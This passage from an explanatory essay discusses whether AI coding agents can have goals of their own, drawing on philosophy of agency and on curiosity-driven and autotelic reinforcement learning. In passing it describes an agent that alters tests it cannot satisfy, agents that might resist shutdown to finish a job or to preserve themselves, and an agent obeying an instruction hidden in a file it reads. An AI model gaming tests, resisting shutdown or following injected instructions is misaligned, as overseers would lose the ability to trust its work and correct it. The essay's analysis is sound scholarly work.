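### Does it have to be alive?

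Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive in conditions that call for active regulation is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. The most developed alternative to metabolism is sensorimotor autonomy, in which habits of perceiving and moving keep themselves going. For example, smoking after every coffee strengthens the tendency to do it again, which leads to the next cigarette. If the smoker stops, the habit gradually fades. The habit therefore needs certain conditions to persist, and these can conflict with what the smoker's body needs to survive.

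Researchers have applied the three conditions to a computer model of this idea. In the model, a simple simulated robot tends to repeat what it did before when its sensor readings and movements were similar. Each repetition strengthens the stored pattern, and unused patterns weaken. If the robot gets into the habit of circling a light, circling reinforces the pattern that keeps it doing so. The analysis found that some self-sustaining habits of this kind count as autonomous individuals, and that they can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. The candidate agent is the habit, not the robot's body. Nothing in the simulation is alive, so being non-living doesn't appear to prevent software from having the right kind of organisation.

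The assigned agent has something like habits, such as rerunning the tests after an edit. But its weights preserve these tendencies whether or not it acts on them. An agent would come closer to having self-sustaining habits if its notes expired unless it kept using them, and if those notes led it to do the things that renewed them.

Tomczyk argues that a system can be an agent without being alive as a whole. When someone works through a problem with a computer program, each responds to what the other just did. Tomczyk counts the two together as one system that meets all three conditions, although only the person is alive. By the same reasoning, the developer and the coding agent could together form an agent even if the coding agent isn't one by itself. But Tomczyk grants that the person supplies the intentions and values, so the argument shows only that an agent can have lifeless parts, not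 that it can consist entirely of them.

This approach also makes an agent's boundaries harder to determine. Tomczyk cites Fred Cummins, who returned to the example of the kitten. If an observer treats the mother and her kitten as one system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from inside that system, so the cat family meets the conditions for agency. The conditions were supposed to identify individuals without an observer's help, but on this view they depend on what the observer chooses to count as one system.

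John Mingers objects to calling a company autopoietic, because an autopoietic system produces its own parts and a company doesn't produce its employees, who can leave or belong to other groups. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications as the parts, since each one gives rise to more. But he counted something as communication only if the recipient understood it. We would therefore have to settle whether language models understand anything before counting a team of coding agents that answer one another's messages all day as autopoietic.

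Stapleton and Froese offer a more practical test by comparing flocks with insect colonies. A simulated flock needs only three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' speed, and stay near the centre. The flock exists exactly as long as the birds follow these rules, so it can't be in trouble and recover. When an ant colony's food supply or temperature drifts, the ants change what they do and bring it back within limits. To resemble a colony, a team of coding agents would have to detect that the team itself was breaking down and reorganise to save it.

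### Origin and nature

Critics may suspect that enactivists have confused how agency began with what it is. The first agents on Earth were organisms that had to keep themselves going, and they evolved perception and memory because these helped them survive. It doesn't follow that everything with perception and memory must struggle to survive. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, even though flight evolved in animals that flap their wings.

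This criticism doesn't quite apply to *Defining Agency*, because the paper's definition concerns how a system works now. A cell that chemists assembled this morning would meet it, despite having no evolutionary past, if the cell's processes sustained and regulated one another in the right way. Butlin's account depends far more on history, because it counts an output as an action because of how the system learned to produce it.

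An enactivist can also object to the comparison with flight. We can tell that something is flying without asking whose standards it meets, but an action must belong to an individual and be able to fail by that individual's standards. Self-maintenance is meant to explain both what makes something an individual and where its standards come from. A critic who rejects this explanation needs another, such as the capacity to reflect on one's goals and endorse them.

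People who act against their own survival are a harder problem. The longer a hunger striker holds out, the more she harms her body. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that metabolism is only one of the things a person maintains. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person's tasks as part of a network of interests and plans that ultimately serves to preserve an identity. Their example is someone who struggles to write a sentence correctly because they identify as a philosopher. Similarly, the hunger striker may be preserving her identity as a campaigner.

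This is a plausible account of the hunger striker, but it weakens the case against software. If a set of commitments can keep itself going, it isn't enough to point out that a coding agent's hardware is safe. We would have to ask whether the agent's commitments support one another and whether they would fade if it stopped acting on them. Enactivists also risk explaining any action at all by finding some identity for it to preserve. To avoid this, they need to say in advance which identity is at stake and what would damage it.

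### An agent that pays for its server

Suppose the developer gives a coding agent an account with £30 in it. Its server costs £10 a day, and it earns £5 for each test it repairs. If the balance reaches zero, a script deletes the agent's memory and shuts it down permanently. The agent needs to repair two tests a day to survive, so failing at its work threatens its existence. The developer could write the few lines of billing code for this in an afternoon. If that is enough to turn a tool into an agent, the definition seems too weak.

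Enactivists have a good answer in Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which requires that an agent's norms come from its own organisation and that its identity be at stake "at the proper level". Here the threat comes from the developer's script, and the agent would work exactly as before if the developer deleted that script, whereas nobody can exempt a bacterium from needing energy. The agent's earnings also do not repair or rebuild any of the parts that do its work.

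When an agent pays its server bill, it only stops someone else from switching it off. Someone could object that the bill reflects a physical need, since servers need electricity, and that zoo animals also depend on keepers who could stop feeding them. But even a zoo animal turns the food it is given into muscle and blood.

An engineer could narrow this gap by making the agent responsible for more of its own upkeep. It might rent its own machines, repair damaged files from its own backups, and retrain its model when changes in other software made it unreliable. It would need the machines to retrain the model, income to rent the machines, and a working model to earn the income. If the agent also adjusted its work to keep all this going, it would have a strong claim to meet the three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly allow for agents without a metabolism, so they would have little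 reason to exclude it, though it would have had to do much of its own maintenance to qualify.

This agent and the assigned agent could repair the same date test with the same commands. Barandiaran and Almendros would have to describe the two repairs differently, because they use "action" for what agents do and "operation" for what machines do. The distinction doesn't matter to a developer who wants the right dates, but it could matter when the developer wants to switch the agent off. The assigned agent might resist shutdown to finish its job, but the self-maintaining agent would have a reason to resist shutdown no matter what its job was. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of genuine agency may be a safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms can also revolt.

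## What makes a goal the agent's own?

Engineers who call a coding agent autonomous usually mean that it can work for long stretches without human direction. Philosophers use the same word for self-government, which means acting on aims and standards that are one's own. A sentry who follows standing orders for a month without hearing from anyone has more autonomy in the engineers' sense than a volunteer who phones headquarters every ten minutes. But the volunteer may well be more self-governing if she is there because she has thought about the cause and believes in it.

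In coding agents, operational autonomy can grow while self-government stays the same. In Sobal and colleagues' experiment, more detailed error messages let the strongest model do more than five times as much work before it failed, but its goals were no more its own, because they all still came from the requests.

Even a system that forms its own hypotheses may govern itself very little. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments for a robot to run, and uses the results to propose more hypotheses. Such a laboratory can operate for a long time without human feedback, but people still prescribe what it does and how. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reserve the word "authentic" for agents whose own history shapes what they do. They regard self-government, in which an agent follows rules it has made for itself, as more advanced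 still.

### Endorsement, history and principle

A coding agent might have goals from several sources. The assigned agent got one from its prompt, when the developer told it to make the failing date test pass. It invented the subgoal of finding out how the function reads 25 April. Faulty rewards in training might also have given it an unintended tendency to alter tests it can't satisfy. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which of a person's goals are really their own, and these lead to different conclusions about the agent's goals.

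In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt asks whether people want to be moved by the desires that move them. He imagines three drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict hates it and wishes it had no power over him. The willing addict is glad of it and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The craving belongs to the willing addict in a way that it doesn't belong to the unwilling one, even if neither could get rid of it.

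A coding agent that accepts every request it receives is like the wanton. Many agents, though, refuse some requests, such as requests to write software that steals passwords. If the same standard that leads an agent to refuse one job leads it to accept another, it comes closer to endorsing the job it accepts.

The tendency to alter tests could be more like the unwilling addict's craving. Suppose the agent writes in its memory file, "I tend to edit tests when I'm stuck, so compare them with the last saved version before finishing." If it does this in later sessions and undoes its own edits, it is acting like an addict who gives a friend the key to the medicine cabinet. If the note doesn't change what the agent does, it is weak evidence of any attitude towards the tendency.

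Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the whole person wants. A third level raises the same question. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when someone is wholehearted and has no wish to reconsider. This answer helps less with the coding agent, because the same training may have produced both the habit of editing tests and the disapproval of it. A company could also train a model to be wholehearted about whatever the company wanted.

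John Christman and Alfred Mele look at how a desire arose. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman asks whether the person resisted the process that produced the desire, or would have resisted it had they paid attention. The person must be able to reflect on that process with at least minimal rationality, free from self-deception and from influences that prevent reflection.

Mele's best-known example, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), compares two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has been devoted to her work for many years, while Beth cares about other things too. Their dean then has brainwashers give Beth Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her hard work as sincerely as Ann does. Mele argues that Beth is not autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life.

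A coding agent can acquire a goal in a similar way. If someone hides an instruction in a file the agent has to read, and the agent follows it without considering whether it should, the new goal has bypassed whatever judgement the agent has. The developer's request is a less clear case, since the agent might have been able to refuse it.

Training is harder to classify. The brainwashers replaced values that Beth already had, whereas a neural network usually starts with random weights and has no values to replace. The earliest stage of training doesn't seem to be one of the histories that Mele's condition rules out, because there is no agent yet to bypass. Retraining a model that already has settled tendencies is much more like what happened to Beth. By this test, a model's earliest tendencies have a better claim to be its own than the manners its maker added later.

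Immanuel Kant set a more demanding standard in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He held that people govern themselves only when they act on principles they give themselves and could also will everyone to act on. He thought that people who act from inclination are still governed by something other than their own reason. His example is a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but on a principle that would permit cheating if it were more profitable.

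An agent that leaves the expected date alone only because training penalised such edits is like that shopkeeper. It would come closer to Kant's standard if, like a rational agent in Long and colleagues' sense, it acted on a principle against weakening tests. Accepting someone else's goal doesn't rule out self-government, since a person can take on a friend's project out of a principle of helping. But an agent whose only principle is "do what the latest message says" lets whoever writes the message choose all its other principles. It could hardly will that everyone follow this principle, because then no one could rely on anyone to finish a requested task.

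| Test | The prompted goal: make the date test pass | The invented subgoal: try 25 April | The trained tendency: alter difficult tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does the agent endorse being moved by it? | Possibly, if it has a standard for accepting requests | Only as far as it endorses the repair | No, if it acts to curb the tendency |
| Christman: would it have resisted acquiring it? | Depends on what it would refuse | Probably not, because its own reasoning led there | Perhaps, if it learned how the faulty reward worked |
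| Mele: did the goal bypass its control? | Unclear for an open request | No | More plausibly in later training than at the start |
| Kant: does it act on a principle it gives itself? | Only if such a principle tells it to help | Not by itself, because the subgoal is a means | No, because this is an inclination |

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the Kantian standard requires some form of consciousness. Kantians also try to derive morality from what it takes to act at all, so that it binds every agent, whatever that agent wants, as Fyfe (2023) explains in *Constructing Our Moral World*. If they are right, a coding agent that really acts has moral obligations even when its prompt mentions none.

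### Shea on imposed purposes

These tests suit adults who can reflect on their desires, but a hare running from a fox also seems to have a purpose of its own. Nicholas Shea's account covers animals as well as people. His *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026) summarises a new paper, *Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own*. Shea argues that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, whereas rocks and glaciers are merely links in chains of cause and effect. But AI agents, he says, currently act for purposes imposed from outside, while organisms have purposes of their own.

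Shea says that purposes arise in nature "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and that current AI systems lack this. His earlier work suggests how purpose and behaviour could support each other. There, Shea describes natural selection and learning as stabilising processes, which can explain why a system keeps producing certain results. Take a squirrel looking for buried nuts:

1. The squirrel can find nuts under leaves or snow, and changes its search when one method fails.
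2. Eating the nuts keeps it alive, teaches it where to look, and helps it leave offspring that search in similar ways.
3. The searching therefore continues partly because of what earlier searches achieved.
4. This makes finding nuts something the search is for, so a search that turns up only stones has failed.

Shea calls a result that counts as success in this sense a task function. In this earlier account, a designer's intention can also supply a task function, which is how controlling the temperature becomes the thermostat's task. On a natural reading of the new argument, the squirrel's purpose comes from the first kind of source and the thermostat's from its designer's intention. The four steps don't require cells or metabolism, which fits Shea's claim that the difference is not "organocentric". He thinks AI systems could develop purposes of their own, and sees "tiny hints" of this already.

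Shea also holds that a system doesn't gain purposes of its own merely by pursuing goals that its developers dislike. A satnav that directs a driver to the wrong Newport has departed from the driver's wishes, but it hasn't acquired a destination of its own. The same reasoning would apply to the model's tendency to alter tests. Nobody wanted this tendency, but it came from a standard of success that people set up. An altered test in the shop's repository does nothing to sustain the tendency, whereas the nuts sustain the squirrel's searching.

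But reinforcement learning is also a kind of learning. On Butlin's account, an agent trained this way learns to read a function because of what reading it leads to, much as the squirrel learns where to dig. Shea could reply that the company decided what would count as a reward. But a dog's owner decides when the dog gets a biscuit, and the dog still seems to sit for a purpose of its own, to get the biscuit.

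Shea could instead appeal to survival, since the biscuit feeds the dog and a reward signal doesn't feed anything. But the 2026 symposium abstract *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions* challenges the role of survival in his earlier account. It argues that a process sets a standard of success only if it favours some outcomes over others because of their consequences, which mere persistence doesn't do. If that is right, standards of success must come mainly from natural selection and learning from feedback, and the training of language models resembles learning from feedback.

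An agent might move towards purposes of its own if the results of its work determined what it kept doing. The agent that went looking for misdated orders without a task could keep a notebook of questions, return to the kinds that had led to discoveries and drop the rest. After a year, it might search for impossible records because earlier searches had succeeded. Its initial idea of a discovery would still have come from training, but much of what it pursued would have come from its own history. Shea doesn't urge anyone to build such systems. He thinks seeing the alternatives lets people choose to make AI systems increasingly powerful as tools while living things remain the only source of purpose.

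### Cochrane on goals that need a person behind them

The philosopher Tom Cochrane takes a stricter view in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He starts from Franz Brentano's idea that mental states are always about something. In his view, seeing or thinking of something means trying to pick it out, so he treats a mental state as a task performed to achieve a goal. Whether AI agents have minds then depends on whether they have goals of their own. Cochrane says we should credit a program with agency only if its goals don't depend on a human. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a book, although its words refer to things.

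Cochrane accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected subgoals, but argues that these are "literally meaningless" apart from the aims people set. A footballer runs past a defender to score, and scoring has a point only because she is playing football. Likewise, trying out 25 April had a point because someone wanted the dates fixed.

Cochrane says that the goals driving these systems come from the people who program and instruct them. This fits the assigned agent well. It fits less well with the tendency to alter tests, because nobody set that aim, and a company can train a tendency into a model without intending to. Shea's account handles this case better, because on his view a purpose can be imposed without anyone wanting it.

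Subgoals can also outlast the goals they served. The psychologist Gordon Allport observed in 1937 that a former sailor may long for the sea after he no longer needs it for a living. Someone who learned to dribble a football to score may later enjoy doing it alone on a beach. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested still sometimes picked up a key that had once been useful as a means to an end but no longer opened anything.

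Cochrane could answer that the sailor misses the sea but the model doesn't miss the key. This is a fair reply, but it relies on what the sailor cares about, not on how his goals fit together. Caring is also central to Cochrane's own account, in which genuine agents have goals in order to promote what they care about. Cochrane argues that living things can generate goals because their mental activity develops out of the processes that rebuild their bodies and keep them alive, and concludes that AI agents are unlikely to care about anything independently.

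Shea and Cochrane therefore agree that current AI agents lack goals of their own. Shea thinks these systems have real purposes that come from elsewhere, while Cochrane thinks it is misleading to call them agents. They would probably also look for different evidence that a future system had its own goals. Cochrane would want its activity to have something like the connection that minds have to life. On Shea's account, a system that was nothing like a living body could qualify, as long as its purposes arose in the right way.

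### The parity argument

It seems unfair to hold a goal's outside origin against a coding agent if human goals have outside origins too. Evolution gave children hunger and curiosity, and parents and schools gave them many of their other aims. One can set out the objection like this:

1. Suppose that a goal isn't an agent's own if it comes from a process that the agent neither chose nor controlled.
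2. People's earliest goals come from their genes and upbringing, which they neither chose nor controlled.
3. People form later goals in the light of earlier ones and of circumstances, so those goals also come from things they didn't ultimately choose or control.
4. It would follow that nobody has any goals of their own.
5. But people do have goals of their own, such as a nurse's resolve to finish her training.
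6. So the supposition in step 1 is false, and an outside origin isn't enough to show that a coding agent's goals aren't its own.

Someone could reject step 5 instead. Galen Strawson used similar reasoning in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. A critic of AI agency who rejects step 5 must draw the same conclusion about the nurse as about the software.

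The argument doesn't show that any coding agent has goals of its own, but it does mean that critics must find another difference between agents and people. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) gives the general form of the critics' argument. It says that an original agent, meaning one whose agency doesn't derive from its designer's, must have some property P, and that no machine can have P, so no machine can be an original agent. Whether this argument succeeds depends on which property is chosen as P.

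In 1981, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker proposed that P was a first-person perspective, which third-person information could not supply. She thought that forming an intention required thinking something like "I shall do this". Berkich objects that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time he needed to escape. Baker later allowed that dogs have a simpler first-person perspective without any concept of themselves. She also came to argue that being made for a purpose is not a defect in an object, so she wouldn't treat merely having a designer as the missing difference.

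One suggestion is that evolution leaves an animal much more to decide than a developer leaves an AI agent. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes genes as imposing biases, such as making a hare generally cautious, while the hare decides for itself whether to run, hide or fight. In one view the article reports, agency is the ability to set such immediate goals and act to attain them. By that definition, the assigned agent has agency too, because the developer didn't tell it which file to open or which date to try. If agency also requires the larger goal to be an agent's own, we need to explain why survival or reproduction counts as the hare's own goal.

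### History, endorsement and survival as replies

The historical reply is that a company chooses training rewards to get behaviour it wants, while evolution has no aims. Mele's later example of Ernie casts doubt on how much this difference matters. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess called Diana creates a human embryo because she can predict that the man it becomes will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up, reflects and makes decisions much as anyone does. The same embryo could instead have formed by chance, and the same life could have followed. It seems odd that a goal could be Ernie's own in the second life but not in the first, when the only difference is the intention of someone he never met. Mele devised the case to challenge people who think free action is possible in a deterministic world, but it is also a problem for anyone who thinks a designer's intention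 decides whether a goal is the agent's own.

A better historical reply is that people take part in forming their goals. A ten-year-old can argue with her parents, disappoint them, and judge what they tell her by what she already cares about. A model in training usually has no comparable say. Reinforcement learning does strengthen behaviour that the model produced, so its earlier tendencies influence its later ones, but this isn't the same as considering a change and accepting it. The reply is weakest at the beginning of life, because a newborn has no more say in her first desires than a network has in its first tendencies. It also gives no reason to deny that an agent's goals are its own if the agent has spent years revising them in light of what it has learned.

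Others reply that people can examine the goals they inherited and reject some of them. A man from a family of gamblers may come to hate gambling and give it up. This is a real difference from an agent that does whatever its prompt says, but some software could meet this standard. The agent that checked its tests against an earlier version, to guard against its own tendency to alter them, took a small step towards it. It would need to do this fairly consistently, in line with the unity of purpose that Shea requires of agents. The standard also implies that babies and hares have no goals of their own, because they can't examine theirs. And the question of where goals come from remains, because the man's upbringing gave him many of the standards by which he came to condemn gambling.

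If a goal is an agent's own because it helps the agent maintain itself, the baby and the hare can have goals of their own. Frank (2026), in *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, says that every living thing makes its own goals and is "self-creating and self-maintaining". The hare never chose to be afraid of foxes, but on this view escaping them is still its own goal because escaping keeps it alive. Passing a test doesn't help an agent maintain itself in this way when the goal was assigned to it.

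This shifts the meaning of "own" from who produced the goal to who benefits from it. A hare benefits from escaping, but it didn't set itself the goal of staying alive. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil make a similar distinction. They call single-celled organisms self-regulating but not authentic, because these organisms seem to respond to light the way their kind does rather than in a way each has learned. People also have goals that are plainly theirs but do nothing for their survival, such as giving a kidney to a stranger.

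Some biologists would object to treating survival as a purpose. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, rejects both concepts for that field. A defender of self-maintenance could answer that the idea of purpose may help explain how a single organism works, even if evolutionary biologists don't need it to explain how traits spread. But the defender would then have to say why staying alive is something an organism can succeed or fail at, and not just something that happens to it for a while.

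The parity argument supports the agent's trained tendencies more than its prompted goals. The nurse's resolve to finish her training lasts through a bad week and competes with her wish for an easier life, while the developer can end the assigned agent's interest in the test by typing "never mind". That difference doesn't depend on where the two goals came from. A trained tendency, however, can persist when the task changes, and much of the case against counting it as the model's own rests on its origin. The best candidate for a goal of the model's own might therefore be a trained tendency, possibly one that its developers would like to remove.

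The unassigned agent's question about misdated orders falls between the two. The agent wrote the question itself, and if training gave it an interest in odd records, that origin is no worse than the origin of a child's curiosity. We would have more reason to call the interest the agent's own if it lasted through interruptions and the agent could still drop it after finding that it led nowhere.

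## How can a machine be built to set its own goals?

A developer can build a general measure of what is interesting into an agent and let it find things that score well. If the developer instead told a coding agent to look into odd records, the inquiry would be one more assigned task. Researchers have tried building in such measures since the early 1990s, mostly with reinforcement learning. They call this intrinsic motivation because the agent's reward comes from its own learning or surprise, not from an outside task.

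### Rewarding surprise

The simplest measure of interest is prediction error. The agent predicts what its next action will do and earns more reward the more wrong it turns out to be. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, compute the reward as

r = (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

s′ is the state of the environment after the action. The function φ is a neural network that summarises what the agent sees as a list of numbers, called features. φ(s′) is the list for what actually happened, and φ̂(s′) is the list the agent predicted from the previous state and its action. The double bars give the distance between the two lists, and η is a positive number that sets the size of the reward. As the agent learns to predict what happens in one place, the reward there shrinks, and it gets more reward by going elsewhere.

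Engineers can add this reward to one for completing a task, or use it alone. Pathak and colleagues' agent got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) extended the test to Atari games, two-player Pong, simulated robots and 3D mazes. Many of the agents learned to keep their characters alive, although nobody rewarded survival. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict, so staying alive became a subgoal of seeing something new.

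The weakness of this reward is that some things can never be predicted. Suppose a curious agent in the shop's repository can run either of two scripts. One always prints 1, and the other prints 0 or 1 at random. For simplicity, let the only feature be the printed number and let η be 2, so that the reward is the squared error. The agent starts by predicting 0.5 for both scripts and earns 0.25 from either. If its error on the reliable script halves with each run, the rewards are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and so on, which never add up to more than a third. On the random script, 0.5 remains the best possible prediction, so every run earns another 0.25 and a hundred runs earn 25. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore keep running the random script indefinitely.

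Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that can't stop watching static on a screen. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. To avoid the problem, they train φ as part of a network that has to infer which action the agent took from the states before and after it. The leaves don't help with this, so the features should leave them out, and the agent should get no reward for failing to predict them.

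This defence is weaker when the agent's own action sets off the noise, as if it held the television's remote control. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested this with a simulated car in a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the car visited. An agent with Pathak and colleagues' kind of curiosity visited 90.9% of them. When the researchers added an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers, the agent's coverage fell to 12.8%.

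### Rewarding progress

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, suggested rewarding the agent for improving its predictions rather than for getting them wrong. The reward is then the old error minus the new one. On the reliable script, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, which gives a reward of 0.1875. The next run gives about 0.047, and the reward soon dwindles to nothing, so the agent has a reason to study the script only until it understands it. On the random script, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the agent never gets a reward and has no reason to study it. A script that is too difficult for now also gives no reward, but it will once the agent knows enough to start improving its predictions.

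Improvement is hard to measure in practice because a single good prediction may be luck. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do it. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest round of learning, and reward the difference between the logarithms of that estimate and the actual error. With this reward, the car visited 76.5% of the cells without the noise control and 67.0% with it. The reward protects against noise, but four of the six rival methods explored more when there was none.

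Either a surprise reward or a progress reward could have led an agent to the shop's misdated orders, because an order dated November in a file exported in March is surprising. Since the swapped days and months follow a rule that the agent can learn, the progress reward would also reward it for working out that rule. If a fault had scrambled the dates at random, an agent rewarded for surprise would keep returning to the file, while one rewarded for progress would stop. Neither agent would detect the errors if its features left out dates.

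### Agents that practise goals they have chosen

Curiosity of this kind rewards one action at a time. The agent never has a goal that it could state in advance and then fail to reach. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and their colleagues therefore work on autotelic agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". A full autotelic agent goes through a cycle:

1. It generates a goal, such as "grow a plant".
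2. It builds a success test, a function that takes a state of the world and returns whether the goal has been reached.
3. It practises, using its own test as the reward.
4. It chooses what to practise next by how much progress it expects to make.

The agent IMAGINE, which Colas and others described in 2020, shows how the first two steps can work. It moves around a simple world of furniture, plants and animals while a simulated partner describes what it has just achieved. It learns from these descriptions to judge whether a scene fits a sentence, and it uses this judgement to test whether it has met a goal. It also recombines words into goals the partner has never mentioned. After learning to grow animals with food or water, it can set itself the goal of growing a plant. Its test already recognises growth, so it can discover through practice that plants grow with water but not with food.

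For the fourth step, *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) describes how CURIOUS, an earlier agent by Colas, chose among kinds of goal by how much its performance on each had recently changed. Measuring that change is easy for a handful of kinds but hard for thousands of goals, because the agent can't keep retesting itself on all of them.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use a language model to get round this. Their agent runs on Flan-T5, a small model with 248 million weights, in a text world called Little-Zoo. One copy of the model learns to act. Another learns to predict, from the wording of a goal and the objects available, how likely the agent is to succeed. Because similar sentences produce similar predictions, success at growing one plant raises the estimate for other plants too. The measure of interest is absolute learning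 progress:

ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

C(g) is the estimated chance of reaching goal g, and the vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the measure also picks up goals that the agent is forgetting. The agent then practises each goal in proportion to its score. With some invented numbers:

| Goal | Earlier chance | Chance now | ALP | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the water | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4% |
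| Pick up the lamp (being forgotten) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 6% |
| Grow a plant | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Grow a cow | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Grow a lion with no water available | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the main experiment, Gaven and colleagues gave the agent 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts. Four fifths of the goals were impossible, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind. The agent reached a success rate of at least 90% on every kind of possible goal. No other method did this without goal groupings drawn up by an expert, whether it chose goals at random or tracked progress on each goal separately.

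Progress can guide an agent's choice of goals only while the agent is making some. When the agent had mastered the easy goals but had not yet succeeded by chance at the hard ones, every progress score was zero. It then relied on the goals it picked at random, which always made up at least a fifth of its choices. An agent whose goals had been grouped by experts got past this stage faster, because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group that it could quickly learn to avoid.

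Gaven and colleagues' agent chooses its goals from a full list that the researchers wrote, and Little-Zoo checks whether it succeeds. The researchers automated the last two steps of the cycle and left the first two to people. IMAGINE goes further by creating new goals, but these use a partner's vocabulary, and its success test still comes from the partner's descriptions.

### Rewarding a return to balance

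Hunger works differently from curiosity. A fed animal stops looking for food, and it will be looking for food again tomorrow. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin put this into a theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward is how much closer an action brings the body to a set point. With a single variable, such as body temperature h and a set point h*, one can write

D(h) = (h* − h)²

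r = D(h_before) − D(h_after)

D is the drive, which grows with the distance from the set point. If the set point is 37 degrees, warming up from 35 to 36 reduces the drive from 4 to 1, which gives a reward of 3. Warming up to 37 gives a reward of 1, and going on to 38 gives a reward of -1. The same heater is therefore very rewarding to a cold animal, slightly rewarding to a cool one and punishing to a warm one, without anyone writing a separate rule for each case.

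The agent also can't come out ahead by getting cold on purpose and warming up again. Cooling from 37 to 35 gives a reward of −4, and warming back up gives +4. But reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, say by a tenth, so warming up is worth only 3.6 and the agent ends up worse off. Keramati and Gutkin used the theory to explain why rats that repeatedly receive alcohol, which cools them, learn to warm up as soon as they notice a signal that comes before the next dose.

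A homeostatic agent can adopt many subgoals that its engineer never thought of, such as blocking a draught or guarding a woodpile, but they all help regulate the same few variables. Once those variables reach their set points, the agent has no reason to do anything except keep them there. A curious agent has the opposite problem. It can never settle, because it stops getting reward from whatever it has mastered.

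Engineers could give a coding agent set points for free disk space or for the number of unexplained errors in a log. Each set point would be a number in a file, and missing it would not harm the agent unless the engineers arranged for it to. Enactivists would raise the same objection to this as to the agent that had to pay for its server.

### Goals in words

Language models made it much easier to generate goals, because they can propose one in a sentence. The best-known early example is Voyager, built by Guanzhi Wang and others in 2023, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. GPT-4 proposed a task based on the character's inventory and location, then wrote a program to carry it out. A second query to GPT-4 checked whether the task had succeeded, and Voyager saved the programs that worked for later programs to build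 on. In 160 rounds it found 63 different items, more than three times as many as earlier agents of its kind. But its prompt set the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, and GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of writing by Minecraft players about what to do next.

Without that kind of help, a model can propose dull tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files, a memory file, a system prompt that encouraged curiosity, and an instruction to propose a task whenever the user hadn't set one. Over several runs the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for square numbers. It solved these tasks well, but they are stock programming exercises, which Nachkov and colleagues trace to the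 model's training data. It explored the files around it only if the prompt suggested this, and then often reread the same ones. It sometimes repeated a task because it hadn't recorded that the task was done. Its choices were most varied when it recorded each task with the action taken and the outcome.

Larger models choose more interesting things than Qwen3-4B, which is tiny by current standards, but size alone doesn't guarantee good choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, the player freely picked one of six potions and then guessed the order of its two or four ingredients. At the end, players took a surprise test on all six potions.

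People tended to work their way through the potions and then rehearse what they had learned. They successfully brewed their chosen potion in 40% of the rounds and got 64% right in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people when choosing their own goals, but did much worse in the test because they had kept returning to a recipe they had already learned. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, learned nearly every recipe and chose its goals much as people did, though its runs varied less. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed some of the gaps, but telling them to act like human participants made little difference.

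An agent that chose goals by learning progress would have dropped a potion once it could brew it reliably. The models that repeated a solved potion behaved as if the reward were success itself, which much of their training had taught them to pursue. This matters for anyone building a system that uses a language model to judge which problems are worth an agent's time, as some automated research systems do. Molinaro and colleagues point out that such systems rely on the assumption that models have absorbed a human sense of what is interesting, which hardly anyone had tested. The models they tested date from 2025, and Gemini's results suggest that better training may close the gap.

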